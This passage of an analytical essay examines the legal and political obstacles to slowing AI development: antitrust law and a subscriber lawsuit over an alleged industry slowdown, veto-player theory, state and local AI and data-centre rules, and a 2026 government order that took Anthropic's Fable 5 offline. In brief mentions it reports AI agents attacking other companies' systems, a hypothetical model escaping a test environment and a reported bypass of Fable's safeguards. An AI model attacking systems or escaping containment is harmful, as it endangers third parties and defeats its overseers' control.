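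AI companies could argue that their case is different because the engineers' ban protected their own fees, whereas a slowdown could protect people who never bought an AI product and whose interests no customer represents. This is a good argument for changing the law, but the Court already considered public safety in 1978, since people other than the client use bridges and buildings. The companies would have a better chance by showing that an agreement helped competition, for example by giving customers a reliable way to compare the safety of different models. That defence suits shared tests much better than an agreement to train fewer models.

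Under antitrust law, the default is that rivals compete. Companies that agree to slow down have to justify the agreement, while a company that races ahead doesn't have to show that racing is good for the public.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which they say gives subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are seeking an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

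The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what the companies' leaders said in public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

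Their evidence also includes Amodei's call for a legal waiver. They argue that asking whether the conduct was lawful showed that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accepted this, company lawyers might advise against raising the question in public, and the government would learn less about what companies wanted to do. The conditional offer that would reassure a rival in Grace's game has a similar problem, because a plaintiff can present it as half of an illegal bargain.

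The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down alone, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Huamani reports that they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between for-profit companies would make AI more dangerous.

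A joint slowdown could hide ordinary collusion. Anthropic spends far more on computing for future models than on serving its current ones. If its rivals agreed to spend less on improving their models, it could spend less too without falling behind, and all of them might make more profit from customers who would have no better alternative. The companies could gain from the agreement even if they sincerely feared a disaster.

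The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove their case. The leaders agreed publicly that AI should advance more slowly, but that doesn't show they agreed on how much to slow down or what each company would stop doing. The companies' reported work together could be stronger evidence, depending on what they discussed. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, which may be difficult because OpenAI launched three new models in September.

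A plaintiff might present the pauses announced after the lawsuit as the companies carrying out their agreement. The companies could point out that OpenAI paused after an incident of its own and that Amodei described Anthropic's November measures as voluntary and unilateral. Press coverage up to early December reported no ruling in the case.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe $150 million in tripled damages. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but an injunction could stop them from working together at all. Violating Section 1 can also be a crime, although prosecutors usually reserve charges for price-fixing and similar schemes.

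### The request for an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The request went further than Amodei's essay, which had suggested a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

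The accusation is only partly convincing. If the leaders agree to slow down and nobody else has to, smaller companies catch up, as developer C does in the table, so the agreement would do little to protect the leaders from competition. It would protect them more if they also persuaded the government to impose expensive rules on everyone, or used the agreement to deny newcomers chips or customers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

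Congress was divided over an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow one at one stage of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But in September, Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

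Many antitrust experts also oppose an antitrust exemption because they think existing law already allows companies to cooperate on safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from specialists the Chamber had consulted. Most resisted a formal exemption but wanted government guidance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose whom to ask, so the answers are not a survey of the profession.

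Companies can already ask for guidance about a specific plan. The Justice Department issues "business review letters", which tell a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the Federal Trade Commission issues advisory opinions. A letter would not stop subscribers from suing. Under a law first passed in 1984, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and ventures that notify the government do not face triple damages. AI companies could probably use this law to develop safety tests together, but it was not written for agreements to stop other research.

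The table gives the likely treatment of several kinds of restraint. None of it is settled for AI.

| What companies do | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own training | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several companies pause, each by its own decision | Lawful, though plaintiffs may allege a hidden agreement |
| Companies share safety tests and reports of incidents | Probably lawful if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
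| Companies adopt an open safety standard that each can meet at its own speed | Probably lawful if it is no stricter than safety requires |
| Companies agree on when to train models or how fast to improve them | Serious risk of being illegal, even if the aim is safety |

Supporters of an exemption can reply that the legally safest forms of cooperation are also the ones that delay AI least. The Lawfare analysis argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is worst for a coordinated pause. Business review letters might resolve that uncertainty for the middle rows of the table within months, if the government answered quickly. They are unlikely to resolve it for the last row, because officials who see a joint slowdown as a way to shut out competitors have little reason to approve it.

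That leaves the government to impose the slowdown. Companies may lobby for this together, because the Supreme Court has long held that joint requests for legislation do not violate the Sherman Act, even when the legislation would restrict competition. If a law set the same limit for every company, they could obey it without agreeing with each other.

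## Why veto players protect whatever is already happening

A law that set the same limit for every AI company would have to get past several veto players: the House, the Senate and usually the president.

### How the theory works

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) used veto players to compare governments that look very different. A constitution creates some veto players, such as a president or a chamber of a legislature. Others include parties in a coalition government that would lose its majority if one of them left. In Greece, a new law needs only the approval of parliament. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president.

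In the theory, every player has an "ideal point", the policy that player would choose alone, and accepts any change that brings policy closer to it. The policies that all the players prefer to the status quo form its "winset". If the winset is empty, policy can't change.

Suppose a scale measures limits on AI from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt), and there are currently no limits. Three veto players favor different points on the scale.

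| Player | Preferred limit | Limits the player prefers to none |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Between 0 and 4 |
| B | 6 | Any |
| C | 8 | Any |

Only limits between 0 and 4 can pass, even though B and C both want at least 6. A would rather have no limits than a limit of 5, because A's ideal point, 2, is closer to 0 than to 5. If A's ideal point were 0, no limit could pass.

The limit that passes depends on who makes the proposal. If the others could only accept or reject it, A would propose 2, while B or C would propose a limit just below 4. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that the US Congress has the advantage of proposing over the president, who can only sign or veto the bill that Congress sends.

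Adding a veto player doesn't always make change harder. B accepts every limit that A and C both accept, so taking away B's veto would change nothing. Tsebelis calls a player like this "absorbed". A president whose views lie between those of the House and the Senate adds no obstacle, but a president with more extreme views than either might block everything.

Now suppose the law already imposes a complete halt, at 10. C would accept nothing weaker than 6, so A and B couldn't lift the halt entirely. The same three players would adopt a limit below 4 if they started from no limits, but would keep one of at least 6 if they started from a halt. Tsebelis therefore treats stable policy as neither good nor bad in itself. Whether people should welcome it depends on whether they like the status quo, and he was surprised that others so often ignored this.

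### The same odds for a war and a slowdown

Suppose a country can start a war only if three bodies agree, and each agrees half the time, independently of the others. All three agree 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the country stays at peace the other 87.5%. If a law to slow AI needs the same three bodies to agree at the same odds, it also passes only 12.5% of the time, and development continues unchecked the other 87.5%. If one body decided alone, war and the slowdown would each have a 50% chance, so requiring two more bodies to agree cuts both chances by three-quarters.

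Real bodies don't decide independently. Their members may belong to the same party, follow the same news and answer to many of the same voters. Suppose that half the time the three follow a common party line, which is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance that all three approve a proposal then rises to 31.25%.

Events may also unite lawmakers behind war more often than behind slowing AI. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorised the use of force with only one vote against it across both chambers. An AI slowdown is unlikely to win similar support until after a serious accident. Veto players may therefore give less protection against war than the example suggests, while remaining a large obstacle to slowing AI before such an accident.

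### Evidence from labour law and Congress

In a study of labour laws in Europe, Tsebelis found that governments with more veto players passed fewer significant laws. The relationship was strongest for coalitions in which any party could end the majority by leaving. In the European Union, each national government could in practice veto laws until 1987. Once a treaty allowed a large majority of governments to decide, they adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. But those governments had signed the treaty partly because they wanted a single market, so the new voting rule may not fully explain the change.

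The United States fits the theory less neatly. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills. The minority party usually has that many seats, so it holds a veto even when the other party controls Congress and the presidency. This explanation is plausible, but finding an extra veto player after an awkward result is easier than predicting the result beforehand.

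A US law on email gives some idea of how veto players affect rules for a fast-moving technology, which labour laws don't show. In 1986, Congress let investigators obtain emails without a search warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Few people left messages on a server that long at the time, but web-based email later made it normal to keep them for years. In 2016, the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2010 that the Constitution required a warrant.

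### Policy drift

The email law is an example of *policy drift*, in which an unchanged rule has different effects because the world has changed. A minimum wage that isn't linked to inflation is another example, since it buys less each year even though nobody has voted to cut it.

The idea comes from research on the American welfare state. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, found that most US social programmes had survived attempts to cut them but protected people less fully as the risks in their lives changed. Discussing Hacker's work in *Layering and Drift*, Farrell (2005) explains that supporters of these programmes took too much comfort from the many veto points that made them difficult to abolish. Veto points also make a programme hard to update. Politicians who want to weaken it can block updates, which attracts less attention than voting to cut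 it.

Drift can also make a rule hard to restore. Suppose an earlier government left an AI limit of 5 on the scale above, and new technology reduces its effect to 3. B and C want to strengthen it, but A, who prefers 2, likes it better than before and refuses. If the effect falls to 1, A will support a stricter limit, but nothing above 3, so the players can't get back to 5.

AI rules that use fixed thresholds are likely to drift. HB 286, a Utah bill from 2026, would have covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, so its developer could avoid the rule. Drift can also make a rule stricter. If companies spend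 more on training each year, more of their models will cross the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier.

The effect of having no rule can also change over time, even if the law doesn't. The absence of federal limits on AI mattered little when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, but it matters much more now that AI agents have attacked other companies' systems.

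### When the Senate blocked a nuclear test ban

In 1999, US senators used their veto against a measure of restraint, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear test explosions. The Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty. On October 13, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against. Physics Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* reported that this was 19 votes short, with four Republicans joining 44 Democrats in favour. It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

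But the defeat did not restart American testing. The United States had carried out no nuclear tests since 1992, and President Clinton promised to continue the moratorium. Senators who voted against the treaty also wanted to keep the moratorium, according to the International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). Because the country was already refraining from tests, their veto left that restraint in place.

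The vote left that restraint less secure, because a president can end a voluntary moratorium more easily than a treaty. The test ban also can't take effect anywhere until 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it, so a third of the US Senate can hold it up for every country.

Congress had helped create the moratorium. In 1992, it used a spending bill to impose a temporary halt on testing, followed by limits, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill although he opposed those limits. The bill needed ordinary majorities and contained other things the president wanted, whereas the treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate and had nothing else attached to it.

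An AI treaty that failed today would do more harm than the test ban's defeat did, because companies are still training more capable models. If governments had already agreed to an informal pause, a failed vote might leave it in place. Supporters therefore have a reason to seek a temporary halt first, though opponents could then say a treaty was unnecessary.

### The fight over state AI laws

Veto players have helped keep Congress from adopting broad limits on frontier AI. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only one Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs. However, most bills of any kind fail, and some of these probably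 lacked the majority support to pass even without a veto.

The same obstacles have protected restraint. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI, a form of *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. A budget bill was a promising route because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

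The proposal met opposition in the Senate anyway. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and objected to Senator Ted Cruz's version, which put popular internet grants at risk. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Cruz and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt certain state laws, but Blackburn then abandoned the deal. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed.

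Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In June 2026, a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter opposing the bill, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state measures.

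The administration also tried to override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

By November 2026, the Democratic sponsor of the House draft, Lori Trahan, had moved to "floor preemption", under which Congress would set a minimum standard and states could keep more protective laws. This would remove much of the threat to state restraint, although courts might have to decide which laws counted as more protective.

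Defenders of state laws have had the easier task in Congress because any one veto player can block their opponents' proposals. But a defeated proposal can return. If each attempt had an independent 12.5% chance of passing, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of five attempts passed.

### States as extra starting points

Federalism gives supporters of restraint more places to pass a law. In Congress, a bill must get past every veto player, but each state can act without the others. If ten states each had an independent 12.5% chance of passing an AI safety law, the chance of at least one passing one would be about 74%. States copy one another and face the same lobbyists, so the real chance could be lower. One large state can still affect companies across the country if they would rather follow its rules everywhere than make a separate product for that state.

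But each state has its own veto players, and they face outside pressure. Utah's HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it later died in the senate. The White House had no vote in Utah, but it may have persuaded people who did. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote. One primary is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, but the bill clearly did not disqualify him with his party's voters.

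Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024 and then weakened it. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. States can adopt restraints more easily than Congress can, but a determined federal government may still get them weakened. Utah's bill would also have left companies free to train models as fast as they liked.

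### Data centres need permission

A data centre usually can't be built without a zoning decision, a building permit or an environmental permit. In this part of AI development, officials are veto players who can stop a project by withholding permission.

Many local governments have gone further and paused data center applications altogether. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) says the moratoria of 2025 and 2026 are typically "study periods" of 45 days to one year, which give officials time to write rules on issues such as noise, power lines and the cost of improving the grid. By late July 2026, at least 100 localities had approved one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. *California cities pull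 the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 local resolutions, moratoria or bans that Californian officials had passed or proposed since June.

Voters have mostly backed these limits. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4 favoured tighter control. A week after the election, Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" although it had no applications to build one. Voters who rarely reward prevention may do so when a project would be near their homes and they can picture the noise and electricity bills.

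A moratorium is still a new decision, and its supporters need enough votes to pass it. In Memphis, Tennessee, an 18-month pause failed on a 6 to 6 city council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, avoided this problem by acting without a new law from the legislature. On July 14, 2026, she paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies, said her order relied on the state's existing environmental review law. SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that developers could still get permits if the state had already accepted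 their applications as complete.

Few of these pauses seem to have slowed the national build-out. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found more than 300 local moratoria, but expected them to delay only three projects. Most moratoria covered the wrong site or permit, or came at the wrong time. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the three projects would use about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11% of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationwide in 2027. Its estimate of delays excludes a pause in Texas, so the full delay could be larger.

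Developers can also go elsewhere, since a town can refuse only a data centre proposed there and the developer needs just one town to agree. If ten suitable towns each had an independent 90% chance of refusing, the developer would still find a site 65% of the time. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities were heading elsewhere.

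Even a national ban on new data centres would leave companies free to train models on the chips they already have. It would slow development mainly by making computing power scarcer, which would also affect hospitals and shops that use cloud services. Most local opponents are worried about their water supply, electricity bills or noise. They may drop their objections if a company solves those problems, even if its models become no safer.

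### Constraints that need no new law

Courts can restrain companies while Congress is deadlocked, because one injured person can bring a case and a judge must deal with it. Tsebelis argues that judges have more freedom to interpret laws where there are many veto players, because a divided legislature struggles to overrule them. But this freedom can also work against restraint. Subscribers are using antitrust law to challenge an alleged joint slowdown, and opponents of Colorado's AI law also went to court.

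Under existing liability law, people harmed by a careless company or a defective product can claim compensation. Suppose a delay would cost a company $100 million but lower the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. If the company would owe $10 billion after an accident, the delay would save it $200 million on average, so it has a financial reason to wait. If it could pay only $4 billion before going bankrupt, the delay would save it just $80 million, so it would do better to go ahead. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent against the largest disasters, when a company could not pay for all the harm.

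Liability is closer than a veto to the kind of accountability in Weeks's research on war, because decision-makers expect to face consequences afterwards if they fail. It also treats building a model as an act. Victims can sue the developer, but US law generally protects the federal government from damages claims over its policy choices, including a choice not to regulate.

Disclosure rules also work without a vote on each new model. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the main risks, which is why Anthropic's prospectus contains warnings about catastrophe. Investors can use such warnings to judge a company, and plaintiffs may later cite them as evidence that it knew of a danger. But a company that has disclosed a risk can usually keep taking it.

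A veto can favour restraint when a programme's funding ends unless lawmakers renew it. Tsebelis notes that in some countries last year's spending continues if lawmakers fail to agree on a new budget, so a deadlock keeps programmes going. But much US federal spending needs fresh approval every year, and either chamber can stop a programme by refusing to fund it. This gives Congress real power over military AI projects, but much less over frontier companies that get most of their money from investors and customers.

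## Whether a leader with few constraints can stop AI more easily

If veto players protect whatever is already happening, AI development should be easiest to stop in a country without them. In the earlier example, a slowdown had a 50% chance when one body decided alone and a 12.5% chance when three had to agree. The freedom that lets personalist leaders start more conflicts would also let them halt a dangerous technology faster than a legislature could.

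This arithmetic covers only the decision. To slow AI, the leader must want to stop it, hear about the danger in time, make companies obey the order and keep it in force.

### What has to go right

Having few constraints lets leaders act on their preferences, but it doesn't make them prefer caution. AI offers a ruler better surveillance, stronger weapons and faster growth. Personalist leaders who worry about their regime's security may want AI for the same reason they want nuclear weapons. Others may fear it, because a system nobody controls, or a company that controls a powerful one, could threaten their position. That fear could lead them to stop AI development, though they might target the most disloyal company rather than the most dangerous model.

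Leaders who punish bad news tend to hear less of it. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state went on taking grain from villages while tens of millions of people starved. The head of an AI company who depends on a ruler's favour has a similar reason to hide that a model has escaped from a test environment.

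Even a powerful state can struggle to enforce a ban on computing. China cracked down on bitcoin mining in mid-2021. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that its share of the world's mining fell to zero that July but was back above 20% by September, probably because miners had hidden their locations. The data centres that train frontier models are much larger than bitcoin mines and easier to find. But Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it up.

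Keeping a stop in place may be the hardest part for a leader who decides alone, because a company that wants it lifted has to persuade only that leader. If three bodies had passed the limit, the company would have to win over all three.

The table puts invented probabilities on these steps.

| | One leader | Three bodies that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the warning in time | 50% | 90% |
| Decides to stop, once warned | 50% | 12.5% |
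| Can enforce the stop | 80% | 80% |
| Keeps it in force | 50% | 90% |
| All four | 10% | 8.1% |

Once warned, the single leader is four times as likely as the three bodies to order a stop. Over all four steps, however, the leader is only slightly more likely to achieve one. If the leader heard warnings as reliably as the three bodies did, the leader's chance of success would rise to 18%, so the argument for concentrated power depends heavily on how well informed the leader is.

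### A wider range of outcomes

A leader with few constraints can also speed AI up, for example by paying for chips or clearing land for data centres. Suppose policy runs on a scale from −10 (an all-out national programme) through 0 (leaving companies alone) to 10 (a complete halt), and each leader or veto player is equally likely to prefer any point on it. A single leader gets the policy they prefer. Three veto players act only if they all want to move in the same direction, and then they make the smallest change that any of them wants.

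| | One leader | Three veto players |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a strict limit (5 or higher) | 25% | 1.6% |
| Chance of a strong push (−5 or lower) | 25% | 1.6% |

Removing the veto players makes both a strict limit on AI and a strong push to develop it 16 times as likely, and the average level of restraint does not change. That average would rise only if leaders tended to favor caution.

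Research on economic growth gives this some support. In 2005, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who had died in office from natural causes or accidents. Growth shifted after these deaths, most clearly in autocracies where the leader faced few constraints. Their test counted changes in either direction, so it measured how much growth depends on who is in charge, not whether autocrats are better or worse for it.

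Whether a wider range is good depends on how dangerous the default is. Someone who thinks continued development will almost certainly end in catastrophe should accept the gamble, since a strong push would only hasten a disaster they already expect. But suppose the default risk is 10%, a strict limit halves it and a strong push doubles it. The average risk is then 11.25% under one leader and close to 10% under three veto players.

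Relying on a leader who decides alone is riskier when countries compete, because the fastest country determines how advanced AI becomes. If two countries each have such a leader, the chance that both adopt a strict limit is about 6%, and the chance that at least one makes a strong push is 44%. With three veto players in each country, the chance that at least one country makes a strong push is only 3%.

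### The American stop of June 2026

American presidents need Congress to pass a new law, but they have wide discretion under some existing ones, including export laws. On exports, the president of a democracy can act almost as freely as a leader without constraints.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

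Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But people who prompt Fable receive answers rather than the model itself, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls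 a week later. Courts can check an order like this, but the government may have achieved its aim before a judge rules.

The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn it into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing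 centre, CAISI, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government ended the stop almost as easily as it had imposed it. On June 26 it let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, which had been offline for 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security.

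The episode is good evidence that the government can stop AI products, but weaker evidence that it wanted to slow AI. The order applied to one company and did not forbid it from training new models. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. As Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued, it was hard to tell whether the order reflected concern about safety or an attempt to crush a company the government disliked.

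Other companies still took notice. On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another letter makes the government's review of new models voluntary in name only. The progressive think tank warns that a president could use this power to favour a company his family had invested in.

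In August the administration finished a framework for these reviews but did not publish it. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework gives the government 30 days to review a model before release, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Rules this vague let officials be strict with one model and lenient with the next.

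### A president as the only guardrail

President Trump has argued that this kind of personal control is enough. After industry leaders called in September for a joint slowdown, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted by Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*. He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. The events of June show that he did have that power. But one person's judgment offers no protection against a danger that the person doesn't believe in, and in the same week that he wrote this, Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" during a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

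His position also changed often.

| Date | What the president or his administration did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight |
| May 21, 2026 | Called off the signing of an order on voluntary model testing |
| June 2 | Signed an order that ruled out creating a licensing requirement |
| June 12 | Forced two of Anthropic's models offline |
| June 30 | Lifted the controls |
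| September 14 | Rejected a slowdown |
| September 29 | Signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies |

Trump's reversal in May shows how little it can take to change one person's mind. The order would have given the government no mandatory powers, yet he dropped it after a few last-minute calls (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Kahn (2026, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*) names Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among those who lobbied against it. Trump said he backed off because the order could weaken America's lead. Some of his later changes were reasonable responses to events. In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies, he said he was "looking at controls", but worried about coming second to China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

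Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord of September 29. The accord set no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, and none of the deadlines limits how fast companies can train more capable models.

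Trump has called the Accord "morally binding". The task force that oversees it warned companies in October that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. Signatories may take the new ones more seriously because they all saw what happened to Anthropic in June, but the threat of similar treatment depends on the president's interest in using it.

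### China's power to halt companies

China is the closest example of a leading AI power whose ruler faces few constraints. Weeks classified post-Mao China as a "machine", a regime in which party elites could remove the leader. Since then, Xi Jinping has ended presidential term limits and begun a third term, and many scholars think China has become more personalist.

Between 2020 and 2022, China's government restrained technology companies on a scale that no American president has attempted. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, worth about $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April, and in July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores days after the company listed in New York. That same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in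 school subjects, which destroyed most of an industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

No court or legislature blocked any of this, so China can halt companies. It acted out of concern about financial risk, monopoly power, data security and the party's authority, not to slow a dangerous technology. The campaign didn't last, and as the economy weakened in 2022, officials began promising to support the same companies.

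China also restrains AI directly, and the default for public chatbots there is to wait for permission. Since August 2023, companies have needed to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public, although Trump told reporters in July that China had "virtually no controls". Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone only at the end of August 2023, after months of limited access.

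These rules do little to slow the development of more capable models. They exempt systems that a company builds but does not offer to the public, and much of the assessment concerns political content. Regulators also softened the rules before adopting them. An early draft required models' output to be true and accurate, while the final version called for companies to take steps to improve its accuracy. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered about 300 services.

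Official Chinese policy favours speed. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese leaders also say that AI must remain safe and controllable, but they have not treated this as a reason to hold back more capable models. Because China is behind the United States, pausing alone would not delay the frontier, so its leaders have little reason to do it.

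### What constrained systems do better

Warnings spread faster where people can speak freely. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for almost three days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. In the Fable case, Amazon reported a flaw in a model made by a company it had invested in, and Bloomberg published the government's confidential letter four days after Anthropic received it. But the American system is not always open. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the August framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

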